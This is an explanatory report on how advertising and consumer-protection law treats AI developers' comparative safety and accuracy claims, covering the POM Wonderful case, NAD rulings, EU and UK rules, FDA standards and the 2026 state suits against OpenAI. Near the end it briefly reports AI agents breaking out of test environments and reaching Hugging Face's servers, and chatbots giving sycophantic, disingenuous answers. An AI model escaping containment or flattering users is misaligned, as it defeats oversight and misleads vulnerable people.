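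| Consequences if the claim is false | These range from an offensive reply to a death, so the evidence should depend on the harm |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Customers can choose a safer product, which is a reason not to demand impossible proof |
| Cost of the evidence | Running two models on the same few thousand prompts is cheap compared with a clinical trial, but rare harms cost far more to measure |
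| What experts consider reasonable | Experts broadly agree on equal test conditions and error bars, but less on which benchmarks to trust |

A company's own wording can also raise the standard of proof. If an advertisement says "tests prove" or "studies show", the company must have at least the evidence that the wording implies. Lawyers call such a statement an **establishment claim** because it presents the result as scientifically established. A developer that puts a percentage from its own benchmark in a launch announcement is probably making one.

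For claims about health and safety, the FTC often asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". It usually defines this as tests and studies that qualified people conduct objectively, using procedures their profession generally accepts as accurate. This standard is hard to apply to AI because the profession is young and its procedures change every few months. But disagreement over benchmarks doesn't excuse a comparison that gave one model 10 attempts and the other 90, because hardly any expert would accept that.

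### How many trials did POM Wonderful need?

The FTC and the courts argued at length about this standard in a case about POM Wonderful's pomegranate juice. The company had spent more than $35 million on medical research by 2010, and it advertised its juice and supplements as a way to treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction.

In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), Judge Srinivasan described a study in which ten patients drank POM's juice and nine were in a control group. The juice drinkers' artery walls became up to 30% thinner. Two later, larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference. POM then spent $1 million on a campaign that featured the 30% figure and didn't mention either trial.

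POM also chose which endpoint to report. Its study of erectile dysfunction used a validated 15-question scale and a single unvalidated question. The scale showed no sign of a benefit (p = 0.72), while the result from the single question fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). POM advertised only the result from the single question. An AI developer does much the same thing if it tries two judges and reports only the more favorable result.

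Everyone who ruled on the case found against POM, but they disagreed about what proof it would need for future claims about disease:

| Who decided | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The FTC's administrative judge, 2012 | Competent and reliable scientific evidence, including clinical studies but not necessarily randomised ones |
| The FTC's majority, 2013 | At least two randomised controlled trials |
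| Commissioner Ohlhausen, 2013 | At least one such trial, considered with the other evidence |
| The appeals court, 2015 | At least one such trial |

Ohlhausen (2013) reports in *Opinion of the Commission* that the FTC's experts wanted two trials for heart disease but thought one could be enough for the other two conditions. POM had no trial that supported its claims.

The appeals court agreed that two trials are better evidence than one, but noted that three would be better than two. Each extra trial costs money, and always requiring two could keep customers from hearing about a real benefit shown by one excellent trial. The court held that the FTC had not justified restricting speech this way for claims about every disease.

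The statistical argument for a second trial is strong. A product that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, and about a one in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. But if both trials share a fault, such as a judge that misses one model's politely worded failures, the second trial adds much less.

The case for requiring two tests may be stronger for comparative claims than it was for POM's claims. Srinivasan explains that the FTC's two-trial rule originated in cases about which over-the-counter painkiller worked better. Pain is subjective, which causes more trouble when comparing two drugs, and medical experts expected replication. Harmfulness scores for AI models also depend on judgement and can change from one set of prompts to another. A second set of prompts costs far less than a second clinical trial, so asking a developer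 to test on one would be reasonable in most cases.

POM complained that randomised trials were too expensive. The court answered that a company that can't afford them can make a weaker claim, as long as it is open about the limits of its evidence. POM's advertisements used words such as "promising" and "initial", but the rest of the text was so positive that these words didn't make the limits clear. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have done so.

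Ohlhausen (2013), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, disagreed about some of those advertisements, warning that if the FTC reads a stronger claim into an advertisement than customers do, it will also demand too much proof. By the same reasoning, an AI company that writes "early tests are encouraging" shouldn't need the evidence required for "proven safer", provided that customers notice the difference.

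The FTC brought the POM case before its own administrative judge, a route that is now less secure. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has vacated an order the FTC issued this way in another false advertising case. The FTC can still ask an ordinary federal court for an injunction.

### When a competitor sues

A developer that loses business to a rival's false advertising can sue under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. Consumers can't, because the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that the person suing must have a commercial interest in reputation or sales.

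A competitor has a harder case to prove than the FTC. If the advertisement simply states that one model is safer, the competitor normally has to prove that it isn't. Showing that the advertiser never tested the claim is usually not enough. Some courts make an exception. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), the Third Circuit held that a judge may treat a completely unsubstantiated claim as false.

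If the advertiser cites tests, the competitor can challenge the claim by showing that the tests are too unreliable to support it or that they measured something else. This is easier because the competitor doesn't have to prove that its own product is as good.

In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), the tests measured something different from what the ad claimed. Quaker State advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better at start-up than other leading oils. Its tests showed that the oil reached engine parts faster. But oil left over from the last drive protects those parts in the meantime, so faster flow didn't show less wear. A developer that measures refusals and advertises less harm could face the same argument.

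This difference gives advertisers a perverse incentive to make claims without evidence. If a developer cites its tests, competitors can attack those tests, but if it makes the same claim without evidence, they have to prove the claim false. The FTC's rule partly removes this incentive because it applies in both cases.

The usual defence is **puffery**, a boast so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a case about grass seed, the slogan "Less is More" was puffery, but "50% Less Mowing" was a factual claim. Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), the Fifth Circuit accepted that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was an opinion on its own, but found that it became a misleading factual claim once Papa John's used it with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and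 dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) similarly advises advertisers that a superlative can become an objective claim of superiority when it appears next to measurable performance claims. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" in an announcement full of comparative scores. A court could still call the description puffery, but that defence would be much stronger if it had appeared on a billboard with no numbers.

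### The advertising industry's own reviewers

Many disputes never reach a court because they go to the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry set up in 1971. NAD hears complaints from competitors and opens cases itself. It can only recommend changes, but most advertisers comply, and it can refer those that don't to the FTC.

The National Advertising Division (NAD) has applied the Pfizer factors to AI. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), it examined Microsoft's claim that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" after using its AI assistant for successively longer periods. The figures came from a survey of 885 users. NAD found that such precise percentages conveyed an objective message about productivity, while the survey had measured only how productive people felt. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose the basis for it. Microsoft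 disagreed with NAD's conclusions about the phrasing but agreed to follow its recommendations.

The same problem would arise if a developer surveyed parents about whether a chatbot felt safer and then advertised a safer chatbot.

A case from August 2026 came closer to a comparative safety claim. SafelyYou sells an AI system that detects falls in care homes, and it advertised "industry-leading capabilities and reliability". NAD took this as a claim to be better than competitors and found no reliable comparative evidence for it, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026). OpenAI has also called its protections for teenagers "industry-leading". Courts may treat the term as opinion, but a developer shouldn't count on NAD to do so.

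Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that SafelyYou had analysed more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities. But the company acknowledged in its own report that the data couldn't show that its system caused the improvements, so NAD objected to the claim "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs". NAD also wanted the company to disclose that its figure of over 99% accuracy came from a single study.

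NAD accepted that the system was "proven to reduce falls by 40%" in the communities that SafelyYou serves, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the decision. Limiting the claim to existing customers makes it narrower but doesn't show that the system caused the reduction, because those communities may have hired more staff in the same years.

In September, the National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed advertisements for Nanit, a smart baby monitor. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Smart Baby Monitor Challenged Messages Not Conveyed* (2026) reports that Nanit couldn't support its claim to be the "smartest baby monitor". NAD also told the company to drop or narrow the claim that its monitor "keeps a safe environment", because the alerts in question covered only temperature and humidity. A chatbot developer that calls its product safe for children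 after testing only for self-harm would have the same difficulty.

Other companies have withdrawn their claims before NAD could rule. Kelley Drye's *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims* quotes Kami Vision's promise that its camera "ensures 99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts". A camera with 99% accuracy would still be wrong 100 times in 10,000 cases. BBB National Programs reports that Horizon Brands also dropped its baby monitor slogan, "Always Safe, Always Close", before a ruling. Withdrawals end bad claims quickly, but the next advertiser can't learn from them how much evidence would have been enough.

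### Comparisons in the EU and Britain

The EU's 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising sets conditions for any advertisement that identifies a competitor, even by implication. The products must meet the same need or have the same purpose. The comparison must also be objective and cover one or more features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative".

A developer could satisfy some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose its model swears less than a rival's. Anyone can verify this, and some buyers care about it, but it isn't representative of how safe the two models are. An advertisement that cited only this difference would be fine if it claimed only that the model swears less.

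Comparisons based on secret test questions are hard to verify. In *Lidl Belgium v. Colruyt* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser needn't put all the details of a comparison in the advertisement. But the advertiser must tell readers where they can easily find those details and check them, or have them checked if they lack the expertise. A public benchmark would meet this condition. A developer that keeps its questions secret would probably have to give an independent expert access, and even that might not satisfy a court.

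The court also dealt with unequal comparisons in *Carrefour v. ITM* (2017). Carrefour had compared prices in its own hypermarkets with prices in a competitor's smaller supermarkets, where goods tend to cost more. The court held that such a comparison could mislead unless the advertisement itself made the difference clear. An equivalent comparison in AI would set one company's finished product, with every filter on, against a rival's bare model.

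The EU directive requires that national courts or authorities be able to demand that advertisers prove their factual claims, and to treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. European advertisers therefore can't rely on a challenger's lack of evidence, as they can in many Lanham Act cases.

Britain's advertising code goes further and, like the FTC, requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. It also repeats the EU's four conditions for comparisons with identifiable competitors. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the industry funds, enforces the code mainly by publishing its rulings and can refer persistent offenders to government enforcers.

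### Drugs and tobacco

Drug companies face stricter rules. Under FDA regulations, an advertisement may not suggest that one prescription drug is safer than another in some respect unless substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience has demonstrated it. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA traditionally wanted two, though since 1997 it has been able to accept one with confirmatory evidence. In 2018 guidance, it allowed somewhat weaker evidence for some comparisons consistent with a drug's approved label.

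The words "in some particular" would be useful in a rule for AI. The maker of a drug that causes less nausea than its rival can advertise that, but can't shorten the claim to "safer". Under the same wording, a developer whose agent deletes fewer files than a rival's could claim only that it deletes fewer files.

The FDA approves a drug and its label in advance, but US law lets the agency require advance approval of the drug's advertisements only in extraordinary circumstances.

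Under a 2009 law, tobacco companies need the FDA's permission to market a product as less harmful than another tobacco product. The company must show that the product, as people actually use it, will both significantly reduce harm to individual users and benefit the health of the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. A true claim could fail the second condition if it persuaded many non-smokers to start.

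Swedish Match obtained the first such orders in October 2019, for eight types of General Snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip. The FDA allowed it to advertise that "using General Snus instead of cigarettes puts you at a lower risk" of mouth cancer, heart disease, lung cancer, stroke, emphysema and chronic bronchitis. The company relied on decades of health data from Sweden, where many people use snus.

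This wording identifies the product, the comparator and each harm. It also specifies how to use the product, because a smoker who adds snus to a daily pack of cigarettes may gain nothing. Few comparative safety claims about AI models include all of these details.

In July 2020 the FDA ruled on advertising claims for IQOS, a Philip Morris device that heats tobacco without burning it. It let the company advertise that smokers who switched completely would reduce their exposure to harmful chemicals, but refused to authorise the claim that they would have less disease. Most AI benchmarks resemble the exposure data because they measure something that probably leads to harm, rather than harm itself. A developer that uses them to advertise less harm is claiming more than its evidence shows.

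### Could a government require approval for AI safety claims?

The US First Amendment protects truthful advertising, though less strongly than political speech. Under the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may ban misleading advertisements outright. It may restrict other advertising for a lawful product only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no broader than necessary. The appeals court applied this test in the POM case, accepting the requirement of one trial but rejecting the blanket requirement of two.

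The Sixth Circuit nevertheless upheld advance approval for tobacco claims in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States* (2012), and the D.C. Circuit upheld it for e-cigarettes in *Nicopure Labs v. FDA* (2019). Both courts relied heavily on the history of "light" cigarettes, which companies had sold for decades to people worried about their health, although the cigarettes were no safer. By the time the evidence was clear, many of those smokers had died.

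AI developers have no comparable record. Some of their claims are vague or poorly supported, but nobody has shown that these have misled the public on a similar scale or with similar results. A law requiring approval of every comparative safety claim would therefore be hard to defend in a US court. Approval would also be slow. If it took six months, the model would often be obsolete before its developer could claim it was safer.

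The FTC has been reluctant to require advance approval even from proven offenders. The Commission refused its lawyers' request for an order requiring POM to get FDA approval for future disease claims. When a later order included that requirement, Commissioner Ohlhausen objected that it might "prevent useful information from reaching consumers", as FDLI's *The FTC's More Specific Order Provisions Five Years Later* (2014) reports.

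A requirement to hold proof in advance is much easier to defend, because the developer can speak as soon as it has the evidence. But a regulator must still be able to tell what the claim means. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued in a comment to the FTC that nobody can call a language model as a whole "accurate", because it gives countless responses that often have no single correct version. "Safer" on its own has a similar problem, which is another reason for regulators to concentrate on specific claims that avoid it, such as a failure rate on a specified set of requests.

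### Is a system card an advertisement?

These rules cover commercial claims, but a system card looks more like a technical report. It can run to hundreds of pages, and developers write it partly for regulators and researchers.

The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), about a condom maker's pamphlets on sexually transmitted disease. It looked at whether the pamphlets were in the form of advertisements, whether they referred to specific products, and whether the company had an economic motive. No single factor was decisive, but together they made the pamphlets commercial speech. A system card refers to a specific product that its publisher wants to sell, but it doesn't have the form of an advertisement, so a US court could reasonably decide either way on whether it is commercial speech.

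Other bodies define advertising broadly. The EU directive covers a representation "in any form" that a business makes to promote its products. In the Copilot case, NAD treated Microsoft's technical support pages as advertising because they were part of a website that sold Copilot licences. By that reasoning, a system card on a developer's website could also count as advertising. The British code, however, generally excludes press releases and other public relations material.

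Interviews are a harder case. The FTC's lawyers also challenged four media interviews with people from POM. *Administrative Judge in FTC Versus POM Wonderful Lowers the Bar* reports that the judge exempted them mainly because POM hadn't paid for them. The Commission didn't hold POM liable for them either because, according to Mondaq's *The Saga of the Forbidden Fruit Part 2*, its lawyers hadn't shown that the interviews were commercial speech. But the FTC has since treated some media appearances as advertising, in green coffee cases that Kelley Drye's *The FTC Pressures Press Interactions, Defies Commercial Speech Doctrine* criticises. An executive who says on a podcast that a model is the world's safest therefore takes some legal risk.

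Research papers have more protection than advertisements. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug company sued over a journal article that reported more deaths among premature babies given the company's drug than among those given a competitor's. The Second Circuit ruled against the company, holding that conclusions about a disputed scientific question are closer to opinion than fact if the authors describe their data and methods accurately. It also protected the competitor's promotion of the article, as long as the promotion was accurate.

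The Fifth Circuit was less lenient in *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014). PlastiPure had used research on chemicals with oestrogen-like effects in its sales material about Eastman's plastic. The court upheld an injunction, reasoning that a company doesn't gain immunity for its advertisements by pointing to a scientific debate. These decisions suggest that an AI developer is fairly safe publishing a careful paper but takes on more legal risk when it turns the findings into advertising slogans.

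The legal status of the launch announcement often matters more than that of the system card, and the announcement is much easier to classify as advertising. POM's studies appeared in scientific journals, but the company was liable for the claims its advertisements and press releases based on them. A developer that copies a number from page 140 of a system card to the top of a sales page has made an advertising claim, whether or not the card itself is advertising.

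The card can't make up for a misleading headline either. According to NAD, a disclosure must be clear and conspicuous and can't contradict the main message, and information customers receive later in the sales process can't cure a misleading advertisement. NAD also inquired about a capability claim, Google's 2023 demonstration video for Gemini, which made the model look very quick. Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays in the description below the video, under a "more" button, according to Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*. After the inquiry, Google unlisted the video, and BBB National Programs reports that it remains viewable together with a blog post explaining how Google made it.

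There is a good argument against treating every sentence of a system card as advertising. Developers use these documents to disclose problems, as Anthropic did when it reported a "slight regression" in Mythos 5.1. If each tentative finding needed as much evidence as a sales claim, company lawyers would delete many of them and the public would know less. It would be better to apply the full standard to statements that a model is safer, wherever they appear, but not to cautious reports of bad news.

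### Three sample claims

On a poster, the claim "our safest model yet" might pass as puffery in the US. Next to a table of failure rates, it is a factual claim, and a reasonable customer would probably take it to cover all the main kinds of harm. The developer would then need comparisons with its earlier models on each kind of harm, and a mixed result wouldn't be enough even if the average had improved. The EU's rules on comparisons wouldn't apply, because the claim identifies no competitor, but its general ban on misleading advertising would. The British code would require documentary evidence before publication if the ASA considered the claim objective.

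**"Fewer harmful answers than model X in our tests"** is an establishment claim, so the developer must have valid tests that show it. The phrase "in our tests" doesn't help the developer much, because customers will assume that the tests predict what happens in normal use. Model X's maker could sue under the Lanham Act and attack the choice of judge, the number of attempts or the settings, without proving that its own model is safer. In Europe, the developer would also have to make the comparison verifiable and show that its prompts were representative. This is the easiest of the three claims to support, and most of the effort goes into running the tests fairly.

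The claim **"safer for teenagers than other chatbots"** needs the most evidence because it covers every harm to teenagers and, read literally, every competitor. An advertiser would still need data if people took "other chatbots" to mean only the largest ones. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that customers may take an unnamed competitor to be the obvious market leader, and under EU law, referring to a type of product can be enough to identify the companies that sell it.

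The developer would have to test the products that teenagers get, with their filters and parental controls, in long conversations as well as single questions. It would also need to count the teenagers whom its age-prediction software mistakes for adults. A chatbot that only accepts adults is a poor comparison, since the EU directive requires products with the same purpose. A benchmark alone would show that the answers were less harmful, but not that teenagers came to less harm. The same kind of gap in the evidence kept IQOS from claiming that it reduces disease.

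Few developers could prove all this today. A developer with good but limited evidence could make a claim like the one about snus: "In tests in October 2026, our teen accounts gave harmful answers to 1% of 2,000 questions about self-harm and eating disorders. The teen accounts of the two most popular competitors gave harmful answers to 3% and 4%."

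## How have lawmakers and authorities treated AI companies' claims about safety and accuracy?

US authorities have already acted against AI companies over claims about safety and accuracy, but nearly all of those claims were about a single product. In the cases they settled, the company had either no evidence or evidence that fell far short of the claim, so nobody had to decide how much testing a close comparison between two models needs. The larger disputes of 2026 concern whether OpenAI told the truth when it called ChatGPT safe, and mostly do not address whether ChatGPT is safer than other products.

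### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which it had measured itself. A hallucination is something a model makes up. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

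Texas didn't publish an error rate of its own. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had reported its rate accurately, so the public still can't tell who was right.

Proving the claim would have required a large sample. By the 3/*n* rule, a company must review about 300,000 independent outputs and find no severe errors to show, at 95% confidence, that the severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000. If its reviewers catch only 60% of severe errors, it must review about 500,000 and find none.

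A hospital would also need to know what the 100,000 refers to. If Pieces counted summaries, a hospital that produces 1,000 a day would see a severe error about every 100 days. If Pieces counted sentences, and each summary had 20, the same hospital would see a severe error about every five days.

The settlement addresses this second problem by requiring Pieces, for five years, to define any measurement of its AI's output that it advertises and explain how it calculated the result. Alternatively, Pieces can hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also warn customers about known harmful uses of its products. Texas imposed no fine. It also set no minimum sample size, so Pieces could comply by disclosing that it had run a small test.

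### 98% accuracy, or 53%

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In a complaint announced in April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of about 53% on general-purpose text, where random guessing would get 50%.

The gap between 98% and 53% accuracy is so large that Workado could have found the problem in an afternoon with a small test. On 20 texts, a tool that is 98% accurate will nearly always get at least 16 right, while a tool that is 53% accurate will do so only about 1% of the time.

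The FTC said the gap arose because the tool worked on a different kind of text than customers expected. Workado said it had trained the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model had been developed to classify only academic writing. Such a model could score well on academic abstracts and still be useless to an editor checking blog posts. A developer makes the same mistake if it tests its chatbot only on English questions and advertises it to everyone.

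Workado settled without a fine, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The company may not claim that its detection tools are effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It also has to keep that evidence, email affected customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy, which is sensible, because a tool that is 70% accurate is acceptable if the company discloses that figure.

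### When the claim was a comparison

An FTC case about face recognition software more closely resembles a dispute over whether one AI model is safer than another. IntelliVision advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for either claim.

The FTC could check the first claim because NIST, the US standards institute, tests face recognition software from many companies on the same images and publishes the results. IntelliVision's programs weren't among the 100 best that NIST had tested by late December 2023, so the FTC didn't have to decide how high a program must rank to be "one of the highest". No safety test for chatbots has the same standing, so a regulator checking a claim like "the world's most aligned model" would first have to decide which tests to accept.

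IntelliVision's claim of zero bias also compared error rates, in this case its software's error rates for different groups of people. Taken literally, it is a non-inferiority claim with a margin of zero, meaning that no group's error rate is even slightly higher than another's, and no finite test can establish that. In NIST's tests, the software's error rates differed by region of birth and by sex.

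Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC and was then one of its five commissioners, wrote a separate statement about the word "bias". He didn't think unequal error rates always amount to bias. But because IntelliVision hadn't defined the word, he thought the company had to be able to support its claim under every meaning that customers might reasonably give it. This rule would be demanding if applied to AI models, because a developer that advertised a "safer" model without naming a harm would need evidence on every harm that a reasonable customer might think of.

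IntelliVision agreed to stop misrepresenting its accuracy and its performance across groups, and to run competent tests before making claims about either. It must also document those tests, including how many images and different people they covered.

In another case, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers. The FTC didn't have to show that human lawyers did better, because it was challenging the lack of testing.

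The FTC has since withdrawn one of its AI orders, but that order concerned what a tool could do rather than what a company claimed. In 2024 the agency alleged that Rytr's writing tool let customers generate fake reviews, and barred the company from offering that service. Ferguson dissented. In December 2025, under his leadership, the FTC set the order aside, saying the complaint hadn't met the legal requirements and the order burdened AI innovation. The same leadership finalised the Workado order, so political support for punishing false claims seems stronger than support for restricting what an AI tool can do.

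None of these cases reached a judgment, so the allegations remain unproven. The settlements show what officials consider unacceptable, but they don't bind courts.

### The states' case that OpenAI lied about safety

New Mexico's case against Meta reached a verdict and ended in $942 million of penalties and relief. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, the state argued under its Unfair Practices Act that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't. The state didn't have to show that Meta's platforms were less safe than TikTok.

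Eight states used this approach against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also dispute its claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable. The states filed separately in their own courts, but they have the same lawyers and their complaints share large passages of text. In the title of her announcement, Arizona's attorney general described the case as a lawsuit "for Deceiving Arizonans about the Safety of ChatGPT" (Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*).

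Some of the conduct the states attack made OpenAI look careful. Bernard and Hendrix list OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status, its app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up safety testing.

Florida had sued first, on 1 June, and its case is similar. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant too. It quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and a LinkedIn campaign that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also attacks claims about capability. Here are some of the statements it disputes, with the evidence it offers against each:

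| What OpenAI said or promised | Florida's evidence | How well the evidence fits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Researchers posing as teenagers obtained detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets and self-injury | It addresses the claim directly, but the complaint gives no failure rate |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks | Chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events | Poorly: the task is different, and the figure combines several chatbots |
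| ChatGPT can help people manage their health | People using AI got the diagnosis wrong as often as people without it | It casts doubt on the benefit but doesn't show that ChatGPT made diagnosis worse |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Lawyers submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented | It shows serious errors, but OpenAI could call the phrase puffery |
| A team working on the control of advanced AI would get 20% of OpenAI's computing power | The team got 1% to 2%, according to press reports | It contradicts the promise, if the reports are right |

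Of the claims in the table, only the data science claim compares ChatGPT's performance with anything else's. To refute it, Florida would have to examine OpenAI's test or run a similar one. Results on news questions can't refute it, just as evidence of faster oil flow couldn't show reduced engine wear in the Quaker State case.

Florida's other numbers have similar limits. It cites a study in which, 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. The result is alarming, but it covers several chatbots, and the complaint doesn't give a separate figure for ChatGPT. Florida also cites a former OpenAI researcher's finding that ChatGPT agreed with one man in 86% of its messages while he became convinced that he had made a great mathematical discovery. One man's conversations can't show how often this happens to others.

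The complaint includes accounts of more than a dozen people who died, killed someone or lost touch with reality after using ChatGPT. If a company has assured parents that its product is safe, a few well-documented deaths may persuade a jury that the assurance was misleading. But these accounts can't show how ChatGPT compares with other chatbots, because nobody has counted similar cases per million conversations with each chatbot.

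They don't show which of OpenAI's own models is safer either. Florida says that five of these people used GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for over a year. If most conversations were with GPT-4o, most of the harmful ones would be too, even if the model was no worse than the others. There are separate reasons to think it was worse, including OpenAI's admission that a 2025 version gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers.

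### One week of testing

Florida's account of the GPT-4o launch raises the question of what evidence OpenAI had when it made its claims. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved its own launch to the day before. It also alleges that OpenAI then spent one week on a safety evaluation that should have taken months, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later said the process had been "squeezed" and was not the best way to do it.

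If a court accepts this, Florida could argue that OpenAI misled people about its testing, whatever the model's true failure rate. The complaint alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed, among other things, "adequate safety testing". This charge is more promising than the general claim that ChatGPT isn't safe, because a court can check documents to see what OpenAI tested and when.

It still has to decide what "adequate" means. A week is long enough to run several hundred thousand automated prompts but too short to learn what happens to people who confide in a chatbot every night for months. Florida's evidence about the launch comes largely from press reports and former employees, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer it at trial.

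### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its protections for teenagers. In a statement to reporters quoted in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company described safeguards intended to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit sexual content. It added that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission.

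OpenAI also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. Neither figure is much evidence about the harm described in the lawsuits. If 99% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1% spent six hours, the average would be 13.5 minutes. And a teenager who uses it for homework can also use it to talk about suicide.

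OpenAI's better argument may be that the allegations are out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that they may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. In the week before the suits, the watchdog Common Sense Media said some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

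This is the only part of the dispute that compares two versions of a product. Either side could test the comparison by sending the same long conversations to a teenager's account on each version, if OpenAI can still run the old one. Neither has published such a test. Common Sense Media found faults in the new version, but that version could still be much safer than the old one.

Both sides have also made comparative claims that the suits may never test. After the states filed, OpenAI replied that its protections are "industry-leading". Idaho's complaint refers to ChatGPT's "uniquely dangerous features and content", a claim that Idaho would need data on other chatbots to support. Several of the studies in Florida's evidence found the same failings in a number of chatbots, which suggests that these failings are not unique to ChatGPT.

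Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. Both arguments could work against claims that the chatbot caused injuries, but they are weaker against a charge of false advertising, which concerns what OpenAI said about its product.

### What the states want

Arkansas is suing OpenAI under its deceptive trade practices law and a law on children's online privacy. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that the state wants $10,000 for each violation and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. Florida's law also allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation. The total will depend heavily on how the courts count violations. A misleading advertisement counted as one violation would cost OpenAI almost nothing,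 but if each of 100,000 people who saw it counted as a violation, the penalty would be $1 billion.

The other requests go far beyond advertising. Arkansas wants a court to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until independent monitors confirm the company's safeguards. It has also asked for a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI can demonstrate that they would respect human values. In September, Florida asked its court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case continues.

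A ban on testing would be an odd remedy for false safety claims, since more testing would show whether the claims are true. The states' reason is that some of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in 2026 and, in one incident in July, gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a court could deal with that danger by requiring better containment. An order like Workado's would be a much better remedy for the claims themselves.

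None of these courts has found that OpenAI deceived anyone. Bernard and Hendrix expected many of the same allegations to proceed in parallel in nine states, so courts may reach different conclusions about the same sentence on OpenAI's website. The Florida Attorney General has also announced a criminal investigation, and Platformer reports that 42 states led by New York are looking into OpenAI's product safety and privacy.

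### The FTC's demand for marketing materials

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October, the day of the state suits, the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence.

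*FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy, as well as marketing materials. It also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other organisations. These details come from one unnamed person familiar with the demands, and a demand for documents isn't an accusation.

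Asking for incident records and marketing materials together makes sense because investigators can then compare a claim with what the company knew when it published the claim. If a developer advertised a low rate of unintended actions while its own logs contained many more than that rate implied, the FTC could make its case without a new benchmark. It could also ask for the full results behind a published percentage, including the tests the company left out.

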